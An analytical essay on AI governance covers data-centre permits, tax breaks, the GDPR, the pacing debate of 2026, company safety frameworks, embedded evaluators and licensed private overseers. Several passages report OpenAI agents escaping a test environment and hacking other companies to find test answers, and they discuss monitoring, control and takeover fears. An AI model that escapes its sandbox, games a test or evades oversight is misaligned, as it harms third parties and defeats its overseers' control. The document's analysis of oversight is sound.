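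Ireland is unusual in having deliberately restricted new data centres. In 2021 its energy regulator told grid operators to assess them by their location and whether they could supply their own power, and the national grid operator in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. Many of them already had contracts for power when the policy changed. Restricting new connections limits what companies can build several years later but has little effect on capacity already under contract.

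Singapore's pause on approvals for new data centres, from 2019 to 2022, mainly affected where they were built. Developers built a large cluster just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, though cheaper land and power would have drawn some of them there anyway. One small country's permits are a weak check on AI development because a company that can't build in one place will often pay a little more, or wait a little longer, to build in another. Restrictions in Texas and Virginia at the same time would be much harder to avoid.

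China, unlike the United States, is stronger in power than in chips. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it close the gap with the United States. Huawei's Horinger site suggests that this advantage is limited. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will double its power to 351 megawatts by early 2028, yet its compute would then be only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Power helps most where chips are plentiful, so permits matter more in the United States and chip controls matter more in China.

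Governments can also use permits to speed up development. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to approve large data centres faster. Such an order has limited reach because states, local governments and utilities make many of the decisions that hold projects back.

### Public money behind private spending

People who think private capital drives AI regardless of government can point to the small size of public purchases. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 85 times that maximum. Government work can bring prestige, and some of it is secret, but contracts of this size are too small to fund frontier models.

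Tax rules affect more of the spending. A US law of July 2025 restored companies' right to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profit in the year they start using it. Without that right, a company usually spreads the deduction for computers over six tax years. At the federal tax rate of 21%, a company that buys a $100 server saves $21 in tax in total either way, but with immediate deduction it saves the whole $21 in the first year instead of $4.20.

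For a company that discounts future money at 8% a year, getting the tax relief sooner is worth about $2.60 on a $100 server. A saving of under 3% cannot explain much of a boom in which the largest companies are roughly doubling their annual capital expenditure. The extra $16.80 of cash in the first year matters more, because Amazon, Alphabet and Meta now spend more than their businesses bring in. Ending the tax break would force them to borrow more or build somewhat less. It would have less immediate effect on a developer such as Anthropic, which rents most of its compute and made an operating loss in the third quarter.

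American states compete for data centres by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, estimated in *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. This is strong evidence that tax breaks affect where companies build, but little evidence of their effect on total national investment, because most of those companies could have built in another state with the same exemption. If every state ended its exemption at once, the main effect would be to raise equipment prices by the sales tax rate.

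China has supported its chip industry far more directly. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, through programmes that began years before the American export controls. Huawei's output suggests that money can't quickly replace the machines and memory that foreign governments keep China from buying. Without the subsidies, though, China might have had a much smaller chip industry to fall back on.

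These cases partly support the claim that AI investment doesn't need governments. American companies would probably keep spending heavily if they lost public contracts and tax breaks, but they would find it much harder to manage without grid connections and building permits, which only public bodies or regulated utilities can provide.

### Whether regulation drives investment away

Chesterman supports the worry that strict rules drive innovation elsewhere with the example of stem-cell research, in which the United States fell behind after restrictions in 2001. But the 2001 policy mainly limited federal funding to existing cell lines and left privately funded research legal. It is better evidence of what happens when a government withdraws money from a young science than when it regulates a rich industry.

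The most cited numbers concern the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that deals in the two places would have changed in parallel without the law, and so attributes any extra fall in Europe to the law. Their 2018 working paper found that, relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

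These effects are large, but they are measured relative to American deals. The estimated fall in the number of European deals would be much the same if that number had held steady while American deals rose by about a fifth. The estimates would also include the effect of anything else that favoured American start-ups in the summer of 2018. The working paper followed deals for only about four months after the GDPR took effect, so it could not distinguish investors who had left from those who were waiting to see how regulators would behave. The GDPR also covers American companies that serve people in Europe, so if it hurt them too, the study would understate the damage.

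Later research suggests that the harm was real, at least for small products. Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied about four million apps in Google's app store and concluded that the law led about a third of the apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have had few users or handled data badly, so the loss to users was probably smaller than the count suggests. Martin, Matt, Niebel and Blind (2019), in *How Data Protection Regulation Affects Startup Innovation*, interviewed start-ups and other experts and found that some companies abandoned products while others built new ones to help customers comply.

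Applying the 17.6% figure to frontier AI would be a mistake. Much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed, and fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. A compliance bill of $10 million would put many start-ups out of business, but it is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. A rule that applies only to the largest training runs would spare most start-ups. But a rule that delayed a frontier model by six months could cost its developer far more than any paperwork, and the GDPR's effects can't be used to estimate that cost.

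The GDPR also shows that a company cannot always avoid a law by moving its offices. A law that covers any company with European customers applies to a developer in California as much as to one in Paris, and the developer can avoid it only by giving up those customers. Some companies have withheld or delayed AI products in Europe, but these decisions concern where to sell and need not slow the development of the next model.

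There is still little direct evidence of what AI laws have changed. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models only since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A study like that of Jia, Jin and Wagman would be difficult to do for AI laws, because a handful of companies make most of the frontier investment and a single large deal can change a year's total. Researchers would learn more by tracking particular decisions, such as whether a developer delayed a release, added a test or moved a training run after a rule took effect.

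## Why AI companies say they cannot slow down alone

Several leaders of frontier AI companies now want their industry to slow down. They call this pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without necessarily stopping them. But they argue that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, so they want their competitors to slow down too and governments to help.

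### The racing game

In a simple game that illustrates the logic, two companies each choose whether to pace or race without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both pace and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. These numbers stand for everything a company cares about, including its profits and safety.

| One company's choice | Payoff if the rival paces | Payoff if the rival races |
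|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 1 |
| Race, no penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Race, expected penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty, a company gets 1 more by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI race. Promising to pace does not change the outcome, because each company gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

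A penalty can change the outcome. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, so a 30% chance of a fine of 5 gives 1.5. A company that races then gets 2.5 if its rival paces and 0.5 if its rival races, and it would do better by pacing in both cases. Any expected penalty above 1 has this effect, because a company gains exactly 1 by racing instead of pacing. If inspectors caught only one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed 10, which is two and a half times the lone racer's payoff. This is one reason supporters of pacing want embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with the same kind of access to a company as an employee.

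Real companies also face this choice more than once. Suppose each can see what the other did last year and will race forever once the other races. A company that breaks the truce gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. It will therefore keep pacing, even without a fine, if it values each year's payoff at more than half the previous year's. The truce fails if cheating is hard to see, or if a company expects one burst of progress to settle the contest. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, could be such a burst, and it is also the danger that most worries supporters of pacing.

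The game assumes that everyone knows the payoffs, but companies disagree about the danger. A company that feared causing a catastrophe might value racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4. It would then pace if it were sure that its rival was pacing, so it would need evidence of that more than the threat of a fine. A rival that saw less danger would still race. More players also make agreement harder. If five companies each independently had a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all five kept it would be only 59%. An American fine would also do little to deter a Chinese company training its models in China.

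### Earlier proposals for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. The leading companies carried on. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because models were too weak to act as agents or deceive people in ways researchers could usefully study.

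A proposal published later that year, *Coordinated Pausing*, tied the pause to test results. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop certain work and notify the others, who would stop similar work until adequate safeguards were in place. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though companies would find it much harder to agree on which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous.

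### The calls of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

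A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

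Others wanted faster action. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on September 4, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on and set up a pacing framework immediately. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

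In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet.

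Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

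Anthropic could take only the first step, admitting evaluators, on its own. That step does not itself slow development, but it would let each company check whether the others were keeping an agreement on pacing.

### The replies from rivals and the President

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three competitors endorsed the essay the same day. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Those details included how much to slow down, who would decide and what to do about a company that refused.

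Altman later said AI progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A company could meet that standard while still accelerating, and outsiders would struggle to show how fast it might otherwise have gone. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement.

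President Trump rejected binding limits in favour of self-regulation and vowed not to "stifle" AI. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. Apart from any damage to a violator's reputation, a pact with no legal penalty barely changes the payoffs in the racing game. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

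### What companies have slowed

OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) adds that it was also slowing the release of new models. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about two weeks after these reports. Pausing training delays later models more than it delays one that is almost ready.

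Anthropic announced more specific measures on November 30. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

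Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models' capabilities. A fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. Two weeks would slow the company by about a tenth if each generation took four months, but by half if AI shortened the cycle to two weeks. Even then, the company could produce about 13 generations a year. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and 60 days would allow about five generations a year. The gap between that recommendation and Anthropic's much shorter wait is a rough measure of how much competition limits what the company will do alone.

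These delays are small compared with the acceleration in AI development. The non-profit evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At double speed, a company could stop for six weeks and still make 92 weeks' worth of progress in a year, measured at the old rate. So Anthropic is probably no slower than it was in 2025, even though it could have gone faster without the delays.

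OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of limit. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that on November 30 Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, with the limits rising as safety measures improve. Enforcing them would require companies to agree on a measure of intelligence. Altman has also presented to staff three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* stresses how hard it would be to get all the frontier developers to agree on one.

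### Whether companies could simply stop

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Amodei in effect answers him in a quote in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calling a six-week training delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

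Sacks has a point, because "cannot" is too strong. Anthropic and OpenAI have both voluntarily delayed work, and a company several months ahead can give up some of its lead without falling behind. Investors have not clearly punished restraint either. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning it announced the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. The companies have a stronger case when they say that stopping alone would achieve little. If Anthropic halted for a year, its competitors could continue, and its customers and researchers could move to them.

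In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues that a leading company can draw others towards safer practices by showing that those practices work. He concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate", so copying them does little to make up for a faster race. Amodei accepts that a company can set an example without being in the lead, so the case for Anthropic staying at the very front is weaker than the case for it staying in the industry.

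### Who would gain from a slowdown

The charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry it is meant to regulate, is partly plausible. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company had to advance at the same limited rate, today's leaders would keep their lead. A ceiling on capabilities, such as Altman's, would have the opposite effect, since followers could catch up while the leaders waited.

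Other parts of Amodei's programme would burden Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws than Congress in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with AI legislation. A company that only wanted protection would ask for the opposite. Still, costly rules can favour rich companies even when nobody intends that, so the details of the rules matter more than Amodei's motives.

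The objection about China is harder to answer. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's admission that China would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than the American lead. Estimates of that lead run from about three to nine months, which is too short for Amodei's plan because he hopes pacing will gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research. He would need to lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down as well. To lengthen it, he supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic expects from tighter controls would be enough if its forecast is right.

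### Competition law

Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. The main difficulty is competition law. America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially harsh on deals between rivals to limit output. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers could sue for three times their losses, claiming that the deal had deprived them of better or cheaper products. EU competition law expressly covers agreements that limit technical development.

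Governments have brought similar cases. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies would have a stronger defence than the carmakers, because they would be holding back technology that might endanger the public rather than technology that protected it, but that defence might still fail. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to keep buildings safe. The Court held that the law does not let rivals decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

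Congress could exempt an agreement to slow down from antitrust law, or limit the pace of development by law so that companies would not need an agreement. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Trump prefers self-policing, so he is unlikely to use the act for a slowdown. State lawmakers urged companies in September to agree on a pace, but their letter does not protect the companies from federal law.

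Competition law still allows much safety work. It restricts agreements between companies, so each company can still delay a model on its own. Sharing alignment research is also much less risky than agreeing on release dates. OpenAI supports working with other labs with or without government help, ABC News reports, and Altman expects safety work itself to slow progress. His examples are monitoring and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A company can do both without an antitrust exemption. But Altman admits that they have "significant costs", and competition gives each company a reason to spend less on them than it would if its rivals had to do the same.

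## Company safety rules, outside evaluators and licensed private oversight

Competition gives AI companies reasons to relax their safety rules, so the strength of those rules depends on who can enforce them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing a company's arrangements by asking who can say no. In their account, people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, and if they must answer for failing to act. A company that passes the test can name the person who can say no, give the date the arrangement began, publish a number that others can check, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop.

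Private governance could give that power to a company's own executives and directors, to outside evaluators the company admits, or to private overseers licensed by a government.

### How a company decides that a model is safe enough

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model reaches the High threshold in biology, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.

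OpenAI's staff begin with tests that need few resources and can be run often. If a model comes close to a threshold, they can investigate further, for instance by asking experts to try to misuse it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can overturn the decision. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

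In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology under its safety framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold for that level. The framework led OpenAI to add safeguards but did not stop it from releasing the model.

OpenAI's executives can also change the rules, because amendments go through the same process as decisions about models. The framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

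Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment, its most demanding, with a weaker one. Time reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that the company now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic argued that stopping alone while others carried on would help nobody. The new policy also added regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, which made the company easier to check.

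### Who controls the boards

If executives can rewrite a safety framework, the next possible check is the board, which can dismiss them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its board, and the trustees are not allowed to own the company's shares directly. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold that share through a separate company, and lose its special vote if fewer than three of them remain there for 90 days. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce their voting power.

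Anthropic's trust arrangement protects the company from shareholders who might want it to spend less on safety, but it also leaves them almost no way to object if the founders become reckless. The trust could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but it doesn't approve individual models. Its power has no end date, though amendments could change it.

Under OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them, although it owned only about 26% of the company at the time. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, including that directors would put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits when deciding safety and security matters. Unlike a company's ordinary promises,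 these commitments give public officials grounds to intervene.

The main weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so in a dispute they would largely be overruling themselves. The failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 also showed that a board can have the legal power to overrule a chief executive and still have to back down if employees and investors side with him. Rosenbacke and colleagues would treat the committee's power to halt a release as unproven until someone had used or tested it.

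### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models, report their limitations and protect model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) used a detailed scoring guide to rate each company on the eight commitments, based on public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

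These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that protected its weights well but kept its methods secret, perhaps for good reason, would score zero. The low score therefore shows that outsiders had no way to tell whether eleven companies had kept their promise, not that those companies left their weights unprotected.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including many from the earlier group, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on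 every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved considerably without inventing new practices. Most had not said which capabilities would make them pause development, so nobody could tell if they failed to pause when they should.

The study graded written plans, and a company with a vague plan may still act carefully. There have also been disputes about companies' conduct. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation, and sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google disputed this, and nobody had the power under the commitments to settle the question or impose a penalty. Some governments have since made safety frameworks a legal duty for large developers.

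### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test a model mainly when it was finished and about to be released. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator also needs to know whether the company monitors all its internal uses of AI and how it responds to warnings, which can't be learned by testing the model alone.

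Outside evaluators' access to models has improved quickly, but their right to publish has come more slowly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

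In his September call for pacing, Amodei promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic began to provide it in October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic justifies this compromise in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) by saying that it wants public accountability but that some evidence would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, on more limited terms.

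OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication, but Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers can judge how much its findings cover.

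Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, which asked for less than Altman had promised. No law required any of this access, so OpenAI has faced only some criticism for partly retreating from his pledge.

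### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is the best public test so far of what an outside evaluator can achieve. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

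This reassurance is weaker than it first appears. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it will rise as the models improve, unless safeguards improve too. METR also doubted that its own methods would detect a higher risk. It saw examples, withheld from the public version, suggesting that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

METR's work on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research shows a similar gap between public and private evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have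 been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's statement was accurate but somewhat misleading, and only an evaluator with access to the private report could have noticed this.

Reviews like these can also change what a company publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise an earlier risk report in the ways METR's updated review anticipated. But METR could not have stopped Anthropic from training or using a model.

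### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it for money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is still too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also considers METR too small and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

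Social ties are a problem, but they are hard to avoid in a field where few people have the necessary skills. Evaluators can also depend on the companies they investigate to cover the cost of the work. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of AI model credits, which OpenAI paid for. An evaluator may reach honest conclusions under such an arrangement, but the company under investigation could limit the next inquiry by supplying fewer credits.

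Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. METR has an examiner's access but lacks the legal powers. A bank can't make its examiners leave, and their agencies can order it to stop an unsafe practice or remove the executives responsible.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

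The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Employees can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators. Clear rules on what staff may disclose would help both sides, and the protocols OpenAI published in November have a section on employees' discussions with assessors. But OpenAI wrote those protocols and judges whether its staff have followed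 company policy, so the researchers' dispute would still lack a neutral judge unless it went to court.

### How a licensed overseer would certify a developer

A government could give private overseers a more secure position by licensing them. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) calls such a system a regulatory market. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a low risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, and private regulators compete to develop methods of achieving them. In an earlier version by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, companies had to have a regulator but could choose which one and switch.

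Ball turns this into a voluntary scheme. A developer that joined would go through the following steps:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private overseers that have shown technical skill and independence from the industry.
2. The developer chooses one of these overseers and agrees to meet its published standards for safety and security.
3. The overseer audits the developer, certifies it and repeats the audit every year.
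4. If a customer misuses a certified developer's model to injure or defraud someone, the victim can't sue the developer in tort, the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongful harm. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. If the developer stops complying, the overseer can withdraw its protection. If the overseer neglects its duties, the commission can revoke its licence.

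The protection covers customers' misuse but not harm from the developer's own use of its models. OpenAI could therefore still have been sued over the Hugging Face attack, which its own agents carried out during a test. Ball makes this distinction because AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its supplier to answer for all of them. Courts do not hold a power company responsible for crimes its customers commit with electricity. Ball also worries that, without the protection, judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first AI safety standards through individual lawsuits.

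The electricity comparison supports only part of the case. Power companies can't easily tell what customers do with electricity, but AI developers can monitor requests and train models to refuse some of them. If tort law ignored such precautions, developers would have less reason to take them. Ball answers that certification would require precautions in advance, so the scheme depends heavily on how strict the overseers are.

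### Why overseers might compete by being lenient

Suppose a developer can get protection from lawsuits worth $400 million a year by accepting either a strict overseer or a lenient one. Meeting the strict overseer's demands would cost $30 million a year, and meeting the lenient one's would cost $10 million, so the developer saves $20 million a year by choosing the lenient one. The lenient overseer then gains customers, and the strict one must relax its standards or close.

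Ball proposes collective punishment as a safeguard. If poor oversight of one developer leads to a major harm, the commission can revoke the overseer's licence, and every developer that overseer certified loses protection. In the example, the developer would avoid the lenient overseer only if choosing it added more than 5 percentage points to the annual chance of losing $400 million of protection. If lax oversight led to a major harm only once in fifty years, it would add about 2 percentage points, and developers would still prefer the lenient overseer even if the commission always revoked the licence after such a harm.

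The commission might not always act, either. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one overseer could easily certify most of them, and revoking its licence would expose all the developers it had certified to lawsuits at once. American prosecutors faced a similar problem with accounting firms. The conviction of Arthur Andersen in 2002, which the Supreme Court later overturned, helped destroy the firm and left only four large auditors. Three years later, prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial, and many observers thought they feared losing another large auditor.

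A voluntary scheme is also limited because a developer will never accept demands that cost it more than the protection is worth. If the strict overseer wanted a delay that would cost the developer $1 billion, the developer would give up its $400 million of protection and release the model anyway. Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version avoids this problem because developers cannot leave the scheme. They could still choose the most lenient regulator, however, so the government would have to check whether the regulators achieved the outcomes it had set.

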